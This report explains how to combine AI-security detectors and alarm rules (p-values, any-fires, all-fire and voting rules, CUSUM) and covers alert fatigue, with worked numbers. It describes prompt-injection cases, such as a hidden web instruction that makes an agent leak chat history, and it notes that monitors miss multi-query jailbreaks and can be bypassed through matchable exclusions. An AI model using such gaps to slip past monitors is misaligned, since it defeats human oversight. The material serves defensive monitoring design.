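# Combining Detectors Across Signals and Over Time: Fisher Fusion, CUSUM, and Any-Fires and All-Fire Alarm Rules

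## Detectors, p-values and the two kinds of error

In AI security, a detector is a program that assigns a suspicion score to each request sent to a model. A request may be a prompt, one turn of a conversation, or one step of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter). An alarm rule determines from the scores whether the service lets the request pass or raises an alarm. After an alarm, software blocks the request or a person reviews it. The rule is simple for one detector and one request, but most services run several detectors, and many attackers send more than one request. The operator therefore also needs a rule for when detectors disagree, and a rule for when an account sends twenty slightly suspicious requests but no highly suspicious one.

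### A service with several detectors

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Meta runs in production. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scans prompts and web pages for jailbreak phrasing, which is wording designed to switch off a model's restrictions. AlignmentCheck, a larger model, audits the agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has shifted, and CodeShield searches the code the agent writes for insecure patterns. The components overlap on purpose. In one of the paper's scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a travel site telling the agent to send the user's chat history to a foreign server. If PromptGuard 2 misses the hidden text, AlignmentCheck can still flag the agent when it stops planning the trip and starts summarising the chat.

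Other systems also combine several detectors, and *guardscope* (2026) lists this as a feature of security-focused guardrail frameworks. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) runs up to three checks in parallel, depending on the event: one for malicious instructions in the user's prompt, one for malicious instructions in tool results, and one for tool calls that the user's intent does not support.

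Another type of detector needs less compute because it uses only the statistics of the text. The usual statistic is perplexity, which measures how improbable the text's tokens are under a language model. Scrambled or encoded prompts tend to have high perplexity. An operator can compute it over the whole prompt or, as *Broken-Token* (2025) notes, over successive chunks, which helps when there is a short stretch of gibberish in ordinary prose.

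A coding assistant served through an API might have a prompt classifier, a perplexity test and a check on tool calls as its detectors. Each detector gives every request a number. The operator also knows which account, session or agent sent the request. This report calls any such sender an entity.

### False alarms and misses

The operator picks a threshold and raises an alarm when a score reaches it. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless request, and a miss is an attack request that raises no alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that raise an alarm. The detection probability, called recall in machine learning, is the share of attack requests that raise an alarm. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection probability.

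Comparisons between detectors can depend heavily on the choice of threshold. One common summary of a detector is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two generations of PromptGuard on English prompts and reported an AUC of 0.987 for the old version and 0.98 for the larger new one. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. The benchmark is Meta's own and private, so the absolute figures should be treated with caution, but the contrast still shows a limitation of AUC, which averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms for any service to use.

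Services can tolerate only a very low false-alarm rate because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that processes 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 450 phishing emails and sends about 500 legitimate ones to the analysts, so slightly more than half of all alarms are false. If the true false-alarm rate is 1.5%, the analysts receive about 750 legitimate emails instead. This half-point error would hardly show in a test on equal numbers of legitimate and phishing emails, but it increases the analysts' wasted work by half.

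Default thresholds offer little protection against such errors. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, ran five classifiers from five vendors on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts and found that the default thresholds rejected between 5% and 92% of them. The prompts came from two collections that researchers built to provoke over-refusal, so these figures don't estimate rejection rates on ordinary traffic. They do show that false-positive rates at the default threshold can differ widely between vendors.

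### From scores to p-values

Detectors are hard to combine when their outputs are in different units, because the raw values can't be meaningfully added or compared. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a comparison in which the perplexity test flags a prompt above a value of 106, OpenAI's moderation service flags one above a probability of 0.5, and Llama Guard flags one by printing the word "unsafe".

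The p-value solves this. It is the probability that a harmless request would score at least as high as the request at hand. Nobody knows this probability exactly, but the operator can estimate it from a calibration set, a collection of n harmless requests that played no part in building the detector. The formula, which Bista and colleagues use under its usual name of conformal p-value, is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

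Suppose the perplexity test gives these scores to 19 harmless requests: 12, 15, 18, 21, 22, 25, 27, 30, 31, 34, 38, 41, 45, 52, 58, 63, 77, 90, 131. A new request scores 80. Two of the calibration scores are at least as high (90 and 131), so p = (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. A request scoring 140 is higher than all 19 and gets p = 1/20 = 0.05, as does a request scoring 14,000.

The added 1 counts the new request itself among the scores. Without it, the last two requests would have a p-value of zero, and nineteen examples are too few to show that harmless requests never score so high. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) describes the same problem in software for permutation tests, which estimate p-values from random reshufflings of the data, and shows that omitting the 1 often raises the rate of false positives. Zeros would be especially harmful in Fisher's method, which takes the logarithm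 of each p-value.

On harmless traffic these p-values are uniform. If the new request is harmless and exchangeable with the calibration requests, meaning that the order in which the twenty requests arrived carries no information, then its score is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty. So p takes each of the values 1/20, 2/20, ..., 20/20 with probability 1/20, whatever the detector measures and however skewed its scores are. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this works for a black-box detector. Tied scores make the p-values somewhat too large, which reduces false alarms.

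P-values put different detectors on one scale. A p-value of 0.01 from either the perplexity test or the tool-call check means that about one harmless request in a hundred scores at least that high. P-values also make thresholds easy to set, since an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* gives the condition for a rate of exactly 1% when no scores are tied: 0.01 × (n + 1) must be a whole number, as it is with 99 or 999 examples. With the 19 examples above, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 would never go off.

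Ninety-nine calibration examples are the bare minimum for a 1% false-alarm rate. The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might draw, and Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an unlucky set can have a higher rate on every later day. With 99 examples, the alarm goes off whenever a new score is above the highest calibration score, and the chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 2% is 0.98 to the power 99, or 13.5%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples. In their experiments, the false-alarm rate of one email classifier averaged 0.6% with either 100 or 1,000 examples, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 to 0.2 with 1,000.

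A p-value does not give the probability that a request is an attack. In the email example, an alarm at the 1% level was slightly more likely to concern a legitimate email than a phishing one. Converting scores to p-values also doesn't make a detector better at telling attacks from harmless requests, because it leaves their order unchanged. Tied scores stay tied, which can sharply reduce recall when scores are coarse. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing and got only ten distinct answers across nearly 40,000 emails. A threshold that kept the false-alarm rate under 1% had to skip a whole block of tied scores, and recall dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomised answers per email gave a finer scale and a recall of 73.2%. Punjabi found a similar loss with jailbreak detectors. Calibration reduced false alarms on his difficult harmless prompts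 to between 11% and 23%, but detection on a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

The coarsest detectors output a verdict without a score. Each check used by Kachuee and colleagues returns yes or no with a written reason, so the output doesn't distinguish a request that was nearly flagged from one that was not close to being flagged.

### The same errors over time

Rates per request suit a single decision. A service decides all day long, and two further quantities describe how it fares.

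The average run length is the mean number of harmless requests between false alarms. If a rule judges each request alone and fires with probability α on a harmless one, the chance of no alarm in t harmless requests is (1 − α)^t. Summing this over t = 0, 1, 2, ... gives an average run length of 1/α, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm per hundred harmless requests. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the false-alarm rate of any monitoring rule as one divided by the average run length. This extends the idea to rules with a memory, which have no fixed false-alarm probability per request.

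*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that the average run length is at least 1/α if the chance of a false alarm stays at or below α regardless of what happened earlier. If false alarms can depend on the past in any way, the guaranteed minimum drops to (1 + 1/α)/2. For α = 1%, that is 50.5 requests instead of 100.

The average run length also doesn't show how often false alarms come early. A rule that raises a false alarm on the first request half the time, and otherwise runs for 200 requests before raising one, has an average run length of about 100. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) adds a separate limit on early false alarms for this reason. Even the plain rule with α = 1% has a 39.5% chance of a false alarm within its first 50 requests.

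For attacks, the counterpart is detection delay, the number of requests from the start of an attack to the alarm. Delay describes a whole campaign, in which the attacker keeps trying and the service may have answered every request before the alarm, whereas detection probability describes a single attack request. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the field's usual aim as the shortest delay for a given average run length, with the delay commonly taken at the least favourable moment for the attack to begin.

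Changing a detector's threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Xie and colleagues simulate a stream of scores whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th observation, a change too small to see by eye. They track it with CUSUM, a running total of excess evidence that never falls below zero. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. Halving the threshold would detect the change sooner, but it would also cause a false alarm at observation 112, long before the change.

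### The running example

All the comparisons that follow use the same hypothetical service, which has five detectors and receives 100,000 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. On harmless requests, each detector's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). On attack requests, the mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation stays the same, giving N(1,1). Unless stated otherwise, the five scores are independent of each other and from one request to the next.

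For a single detector, a threshold of 2.326 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. An attack score exceeds this threshold with probability 9.2%, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.326. The detector therefore misses more than nine in ten attack requests and raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, or one every 86 seconds. The table shows results for other thresholds, with the delay counted up to and including the request that raises the alarm.

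| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Average run length | False alarms a day | Detection probability per attack request | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 20 | 5,000 | 26.0% | 3.9 requests |
| 2.326 | 1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9.2% | 10.8 requests |
| 3.090 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 | 1.8% | 55 requests |
| 3.719 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.3% | 305 requests |

These detectors are weak. Their AUC is 0.76, far below the 0.98 that PromptGuard 2 reaches on Meta's benchmark. A typical attack scores 1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.16, so about one in six harmless requests would score at least as high. The example therefore represents attacks that raise each detector's score only slightly, for which the method of combining scores matters most.

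The bell curves are also assumed for convenience. If PromptGuard 1's scores had followed two such curves, its AUC of 0.987 would have implied a detection probability of about 79% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the measured figure was 21.2%. Real scores can have far heavier tails than bell curves do, which matters because thresholds are set in the tails.

### Two choices

The operator first has to choose how to combine the scores from these five detectors for one request. The alarm can go off when any detector crosses its threshold, when all of them do, or when some number in between do. Kachuee and colleagues apply the most restrictive verdict, so a single check is enough to block. The operator can also merge the five p-values into one number before applying a threshold, as Fisher's method does.

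The other choice is how to combine one entity's requests over time. The oldest practice in this field is to judge each request by itself. Halme and Koivunen trace it to the charts that Walter Shewhart devised for factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and note that it can be very slow to find small changes because it ignores all earlier observations. Most language model defences still work this way, according to *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*. The paper cites recent work in which attackers got past even the strongest of these defences by refining a jailbreak over many queries. The alternative is to accumulate evidence across requests, as CUSUM does. A comparison between alarm rules is fair only if they have the same false-alarm rate, since any rule will catch more attacks if its operator tolerates more false alarms.

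## Why alerts pile up when each detector fires on its own

The simplest way to run several detectors is to give each its own threshold and raise an alarm whenever any score crosses its threshold. Under this any-fires rule, every detector adds false alarms to the total. Detectors that each look acceptable in testing can therefore produce more alerts together than anyone can read.

### How the false alarms add up

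Suppose each of K detectors has a false-alarm rate α. A single detector stays silent on a harmless request with probability 1 − α. If the detectors are independent, all K stay silent with probability (1 − α)^K, so the chance that at least one of them fires is

1 − (1 − α)^K

In the running example, K = 5 and α = 1%, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%. The service flags about 4,900 harmless requests a day, even though each detector alone flags only 1% of them. When α is small, the combined rate is close to K × α, so each added detector raises it by nearly as much as the first. A sixth would flag about 950 more harmless requests a day.

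The same reasoning applies over time. In a session of W harmless requests, K detectors have KW chances to fire, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^(KW). With α at 1%, fifty requests and five detectors make 250 chances, and the probability is 92%. The table gives this probability for other cases with the same α.

| Detectors | 1 request | 10 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
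| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 91.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |

If the day's traffic came in 2,000 sessions of 50 requests each, only about 160 would finish without an alarm. Half of all harmless sessions would have had an alarm by the 14th request. This is a particular problem for agents, which may need dozens of steps for one task. A service that blocks a step at every alarm would interrupt nearly all its long harmless tasks, even though 95% of the steps pass.

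Whether the detectors are independent affects these figures but doesn't remove the problem. Five detectors that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag exactly 5% if no two ever fire on the same request, and 1% if all five always fire on the same ones.

Survey data also link more tools to more alerts, though the evidence is weak. Security Magazine reports that in the *2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report*, respondents with ten or more cloud security tools were 67% more likely to receive over 1,000 alerts a day than those with five or fewer. Organisations with more tools probably also have more systems to watch, so the tools may explain only part of the difference.

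### How few of the alarms are genuine

Suppose that ten of the day's 100,000 requests are attacks. Each detector catches 9.2% of them, so at least one of the five fires on an attack with probability 1 − 0.908^5, or about 38%. The service flags roughly four attacks along with the 4,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one flagged request in a thousand is an attack. If a reviewer needed two minutes for each flagged request, the day's alarms would take 163 hours to review.

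Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), d is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate. In the running example π is 0.0001, so πd can't exceed 0.0001 however good the detectors are. The other term in the denominator is about 0.049, nearly five hundred times larger. Catching all ten attacks would therefore improve the genuine share only to one alarm in 490. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth, while still catching 38% of attacks, would improve it to one in 130.

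The fallacy in Axelsson's title is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test and ignoring the base rate. To show its effect on intrusion detection, he assumed a small installation that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives two intrusions among 100,000 events. A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be genuine. In the published test results he examined, the anomaly detectors (which flag whatever is unusual for a user or system) had false-alarm rates at least ten times the required 1 in 100,000. The best of the other systems came close to the required rate. He called his base rate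 an assumption and asked for measurements to replace it.

The operator in the running example could try to meet such a standard by raising the thresholds. To get down to ten false alarms a day, the operator would have to cut each detector's false-alarm rate to 0.002%, which takes a threshold of about 4.11. The five detectors together would then catch one attack request in about 210, or one every three weeks. Detectors this weak can't keep false alarms low and still catch enough attacks to be useful if each one fires on its own.

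### Duplicate alerts

If each detector sends reviewers its own alert whenever it fires, the five detectors send an average of 5,000 false alerts a day, whether or not they are independent. Correlation changes only how many different requests those alerts concern. That number is about 4,900 if the detectors are independent and 1,000 if they are copies of one another. With copies, each of those requests gets five alerts, and a reviewer who opened every alert separately would do the same work five times.

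The extra alerts from copies of a detector would also add no evidence. A detector in the running example fires on 9.2% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests, so its alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 9.2, raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,080. If a second, independent detector fires on the same request, it multiplies the odds by 9.2 again, and the probability rises to about 1 in 120. A copy fires whenever the first detector does, so its alarm leaves the probability at about 1 in 1,080.

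Most real pairs probably fall between these cases. For instance, two prompt classifiers trained on the same collection of jailbreaks may both fire on a novelist's harmless question about poison. A reviewer who takes the second alert as confirmation will be too confident. Grouping alerts by request or account avoids the repeated work, as does risk-based alerting, which adds up an entity's scores and alerts only on the total. Neither method measures how much the detectors overlap, so the number of alerts in a group doesn't reliably indicate how strong the evidence is.

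### What analysts report

Much of the evidence about people who read alerts comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers and networks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. The figure in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst at one centre, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

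The interviews also showed that analysts used "false positive" for two different things. In some cases, the tool was wrong and nothing relevant to security had happened. In others, the tool had correctly found what it was designed to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. One interviewee called these benign triggers. For example, one team received a flood of correct alerts about outdated versions of Java because many of its customers knowingly ran them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the supposed 99%.

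Both kinds take up the reviewer's time, but they need different remedies. A more accurate detector makes fewer outright mistakes, while benign triggers go away only when the system has the relevant context, such as a record that an account belongs to a firm with permission to test jailbreaks. Benign triggers also recur for as long as their cause lasts, so one harmless account can set off the same detector repeatedly. The running example's independence assumption would not hold for such an account.

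Measurements from one operations centre support the analysts' account. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 49% correctly matched activity that had a business justification, 27% were attack attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 0.01% were true attacks.

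There is less evidence on how such volumes affect analysts' judgement. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response when people receive too many false or unimportant alerts. Axelsson expected operators to learn to ignore a system whose alarms are mostly false, but he knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of power stations, mills and ships. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, where a new tool detected the malware and one team passed the alarm on, but a second team ignored it. They suggest the second team may have doubted the alarm, which is plausible but not established. Their own findings are self-reports from a convenience sample, mostly in Britain and in the security industry. They also note that an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that analysts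 did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, propose three quantities that would make fatigue measurable:

- the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision
- the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious
- the drop in analysts' accuracy between the start of a shift and a later point in it

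By their definition, fatigue is present when at least one of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. They also recommend recording mental workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. As evidence for the drop in accuracy, however, their survey cites the perceptions that Alahmadi and colleagues collected and similar reports from practitioners. Only nine of the survey's 87 core studies used real alert data from an operations centre or a deployment.

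Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured analysts' accuracy in a field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed twelve employees of an operations centre real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem. The answers were correct in 83% of cases. This shows that analysts make mistakes, but measuring the effect of fatigue would require comparing the same people under light and heavy loads. Measurements so far establish that reviewers receive very large numbers of useless alerts. It is reasonable to infer that these alerts make them miss attacks, but the support for this comes mainly from what analysts say about their work.

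### Exclusions that stay in place

Operators also respond to false alarms by changing the detectors, and those changes leave a written record. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a web form, because "drop table" is also a database command. The team couldn't switch off the rule without losing its warning of real attacks. A common solution is an exclusion, an instruction not to alert in one particular circumstance.

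Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They compared successive versions of each rule across nine years and 8,234 revisions. They counted a revision as adding an exclusion if it expanded the excluded conditions without expanding the rule's coverage. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and confirmed 83% of the additions that were clear enough to judge, but more than a fifth of the whole sample was too unclear.

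False alarms were a frequent motive for adding exclusions. Of the revisions that added exclusions and could be matched to a single contributor's note, 30.9% had notes with terms such as "false positive" or "noisy", compared with 3.0% of revisions that neither added nor removed exclusions. One rule in the collection watches for programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware does just before it encrypts a disk. It gained 27 exclusions, and 24 remain. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folders and added a comment asking users to replace this with exclusions for the specific programs they run. The original exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later.

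Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops the rule from firing in the circumstance that needs review. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the only ones in the collection that covered an attack technique as on rules with alternatives. But only 71 exclusions were on rules without alternatives, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

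The security risk of an exclusion depends on how easily an attacker can satisfy it. An attacker could match 64.1% of the exclusions that name a file or folder by giving a program a suitable filename, which requires no special access rights. The study covers a shared collection and observed no attacks, so it doesn't show how many intrusions went unnoticed as a result. The risk may be greater for an AI service. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran treat exclusions based on command lines separately because an attacker writes the command line and needs no privileges to match the exclusion. An attacker also writes the prompt, so if an operator tells a classifier to ignore a certain phrase, any attacker who learns the phrase can include it.

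## Any-fires, all-fire and voting rules

An operator who gets too many alarms can require several detectors to agree, without changing their thresholds. A k-of-n rule raises an alarm only when at least k of the n detectors cross their thresholds on the same request. Any-fires is the case k = 1, and all-fire is k = n. Engineers often call these two rules OR and AND, after the logical operations.

### Formulas for agreement

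The same problem arises in sensor networks, where each sensor may send only a yes or no to a central unit that decides. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the standard formulas, which assume that the sensors decide independently. The probability that all n detectors fire is the product of their individual firing probabilities. If each has false-alarm rate α and detection probability d, the all-fire rule has a false-alarm rate of α^n and a detection probability of d^n.

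For a k-of-n rule, let p be the probability that a single detector fires. The probability that at least k of them fire is

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i detectors out of n. Setting p = α gives the rule's false-alarm rate, and p = d gives its detection probability. In the running example with α = 1%, no detector fires on a harmless request with probability 0.99^5 = 0.95099, and exactly one fires with probability 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 = 0.04803. Two or more therefore fire with probability 0.00098, or about one harmless request in a thousand.

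| Detectors that must fire | False-alarm rate | False alarms at 100,000 requests a day | Attack requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 4,900 a day | 38.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.098% | 98 a day | 7.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 a day | 0.68% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 1 in 200 days | 0.034% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 1 in 270 years | 0.0007% |

Each additional vote required cuts false alarms about ten times as sharply as it cuts detection. But the all-fire rule is useless at these thresholds, because with ten attacks a day it would catch about one every 40 years. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web-browsing agents, notes the same trade-off for majority votes, which lower the risk of false positives but also catch fewer attacks.

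### The comparison at equal false-alarm rates

Each row of the table has a different false-alarm rate, so a fair comparison requires adjusting the thresholds until the rates are equal. This follows the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which maximises detection at a fixed tolerable false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% is a common choice, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses it to compare prompt-injection detectors.

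To reach 1% for the whole system, any-fires needs stricter thresholds. Solving 1 − (1 − α)^5 = 0.01 gives α = 0.2% per detector and a threshold of 2.88. All-fire can use much looser thresholds. Solving α^5 = 0.01 gives α = 39.8% and a threshold of 0.26, so each detector fires on about two in five harmless requests. The table gives the results for all five rules, first for the running example's attack and then for an attack that raises one detector's score by 3 and leaves the other four unchanged.

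| Detectors that must fire | Threshold | False-alarm rate per detector | Caught if all five scores rise by 1 | Caught if one score rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 2.88 | 0.2% | 14.2% | 55% |
| 2 of 5 | 1.84 | 3.3% | 26.2% | 11% |
| 3 of 5 | 1.25 | 10.6% | 32.0% | 5.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.77 | 22.2% | 32.5% | 3.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.26 | 39.8% | 27.2% | 2.5% |

On the running example's attack, all-fire now catches nearly twice as many requests as any-fires. The order reverses because any-fires depends only on the highest of the five scores and all-fire only on the lowest. The highest of five harmless scores is often fairly high, so any-fires needs a threshold of 2.88, and an attack that adds 1 to every score seldom pushes any of them that far. Harmless requests rarely have all five scores above 0.26, so all-fire can use that as its threshold, and each attack score exceeds it with probability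 77%. One such crossing multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.9 (77% divided by the 39.8% for a harmless score), but five independent crossings multiply them by about 27, compared with 14 for an any-fires alarm.

The 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 rules do even better. A single low score among the five prevents an all-fire alarm but not a 4-of-5 alarm.

Any-fires does much better, however, when only one detector responds to the attack, such as when only the perplexity test detects an encoded prompt. Under all-fire, the other four detectors would have to cross their thresholds by chance, which happens with probability 0.398^4, or 2.5%. All-fire therefore can't catch more than that share of such attacks, even if the useful detector never misses. Any-fires catches 55%. The useful detector alone, with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 75%. Adding the other four lowers the detection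 rate because they use up most of the tolerable false alarms.

If an attack raises some detectors' scores by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, any-fires catches more attacks when up to three scores rise, and all-fire catches more when four or five do. An operator who doesn't know which attacks are coming can't tell from the formulas alone which rule will do better.

Wrongly assuming that the detectors are independent does more harm under all-fire than under any-fires. Suppose the operator uses the formula for independent detectors to set all five thresholds to 0.26, but the detectors are copies of one another. They all cross their thresholds together, and the system flags 39.8% of harmless requests instead of 1%. The same mistake with any-fires gives a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, so the system detects less than it could at 1%. The operator can avoid both errors by running the complete rule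 on the calibration set and adjusting the thresholds until the measured false-alarm rate is 1%.

### Agreement on one request or over a session

"All detectors fired" can mean that they all fired on the same request or that each has fired at some point in the session. The second condition is far easier to meet. With five detectors at α = 1% and a session of 50 harmless requests, each detector has a 39.5% chance of firing at least once, so the probability that all five have fired by the end is 0.395^5, or about 1%. The probability that all five fire together on any one of those requests is about one in 200 million. The probability of meeting the second condition also rises with session length, reaching 97% after 500 harmless requests, so a rule that uses it needs a time limit or a reset.

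*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser condition in a study of robot arms. Its monitor has two components. One scores the current camera image for signs that the task is failing, and the other predicts the scene after the robot's next actions and scores the prediction. Under OR, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as either component does, and under AND, it does so once both have, even if at different steps.

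Liu and colleagues compared the two rules in four settings, each pairing a robot-control model with a set of simulated tasks. OR did better in all four on their main measure, which gives more credit for earlier warnings. OR necessarily warns earlier because it fires at the first component's alarm, while AND fires only at the second. On balanced accuracy, which ignores timing and averages the share of failures caught with the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, OR did better in three settings and worse in one (0.785 against 0.802).

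For two of the control models, OpenVLA and π0, they also counted which component raised an alarm in each of 150 runs. These counts come from one training seed and one calibration level.

| Rule | OpenVLA: failures caught (of 75) | OpenVLA: false alarms (of 75) | π0: failures caught (of 60) | π0: false alarms (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image component alone | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Prediction component alone | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
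| Either (OR) | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both (AND) | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

Both rules use the same component thresholds, so the comparison doesn't match their false-alarm rates. With OpenVLA, the rate is 28% for OR and 8% for AND, and AND might have caught as many failures as OR if its thresholds had been looser. It is more useful to compare OR with the better single component. OR catches four more failures than that component with each model, but it also raises one more false alarm with π0 and eight more with OpenVLA.

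The OpenVLA counts also show some dependence between the components' false alarms. Both components fired on six of the 75 successful runs, compared with about 2.4 (13 × 14 / 75) expected if their false alarms were independent. The numbers are small, but such overlap is plausible because the prediction component scores its forecasts with part of the image component.

### When another detector helps

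The benefit of an extra detector depends on whether it catches attacks that the existing ones miss. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this on messages between cooperating AI agents, using 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all written by a language model. Their monitor has three components: four text patterns for phrases typical of attacks, a behavioural check for bursts of messages and repeated probing, and a small language model that scores each message for risk. They tried two such models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3, and compared several ways of combining the components.

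| Rule | Gemma 4: attacks caught | Gemma 4: false alarms | Qwen3: attacks caught | Qwen3: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 | 217 | 11 |
| Any component fires (OR) | 419 | 84 | 276 | 58 |
| Patterns and model both fire (AND) | 130 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| At least two of three components fire | 158 | 23 | 99 | 3 |
| Cascade | 419 | 57 | 232 | 23 |

With Gemma 4, the OR rule caught no additional attacks. Gemma 4 had already caught all 130 attacks that the patterns caught, so the patterns only added 27 false alarms. Qwen3 missed more attacks, and adding the patterns and the behavioural check caught 59 of them but raised 47 more false alarms. AND and the majority vote did badly with both models because the patterns matched none of the medium or hard attacks, so requiring the patterns to agree discarded most of what the language model had found.

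In the cascade, the two most precise patterns can raise an alarm by themselves, and the language model decides every other case. With Gemma 4, the cascade gave the same result as the model alone but didn't need to run the model on 89 of the 1,000 messages. This is worthwhile because the model takes more than nine seconds per message, while the patterns take a fraction of a millisecond.

Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the test difficult for the patterns. They filled the harmless half with messages that quote attack phrases, and the difficulty of an attack largely corresponded to whether it contained such phrases. The patterns might do better on ordinary traffic. The rules' false-alarm rates also range from 0.6% for AND with Qwen3 to 16.8% for OR with Gemma 4, so the table doesn't show which rule is best at an equal false-alarm rate.

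Another of their experiments suggests that the threshold mattered more than the choice of rule. They chose a lower threshold for Qwen3 using half of the messages and tested it on the other half. The detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, and the false-alarm rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. By comparison, combining Qwen3 with two other components by OR, at the original threshold, caught 55.2% of attacks in the full set with a false-alarm rate of 11.6%. Qwen3 had given many of the attacks scores just under the original threshold, so lowering it worked better than adding components.

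Gosmar and Dahl found a better case for OR in a separate set of 100 multi-turn conversations, half of them attacks. The patterns caught all 23 attacks with gradual escalation or a change of sender, and the behavioural check caught all 40 with probing, bursts or gradual escalation. Together they caught all 50, whereas a rule requiring both to fire at some point would have caught only the 13 with gradual escalation. However, the behavioural check also flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone legitimately repeated a question, so OR raised 25 false alarms that requiring both would have avoided.

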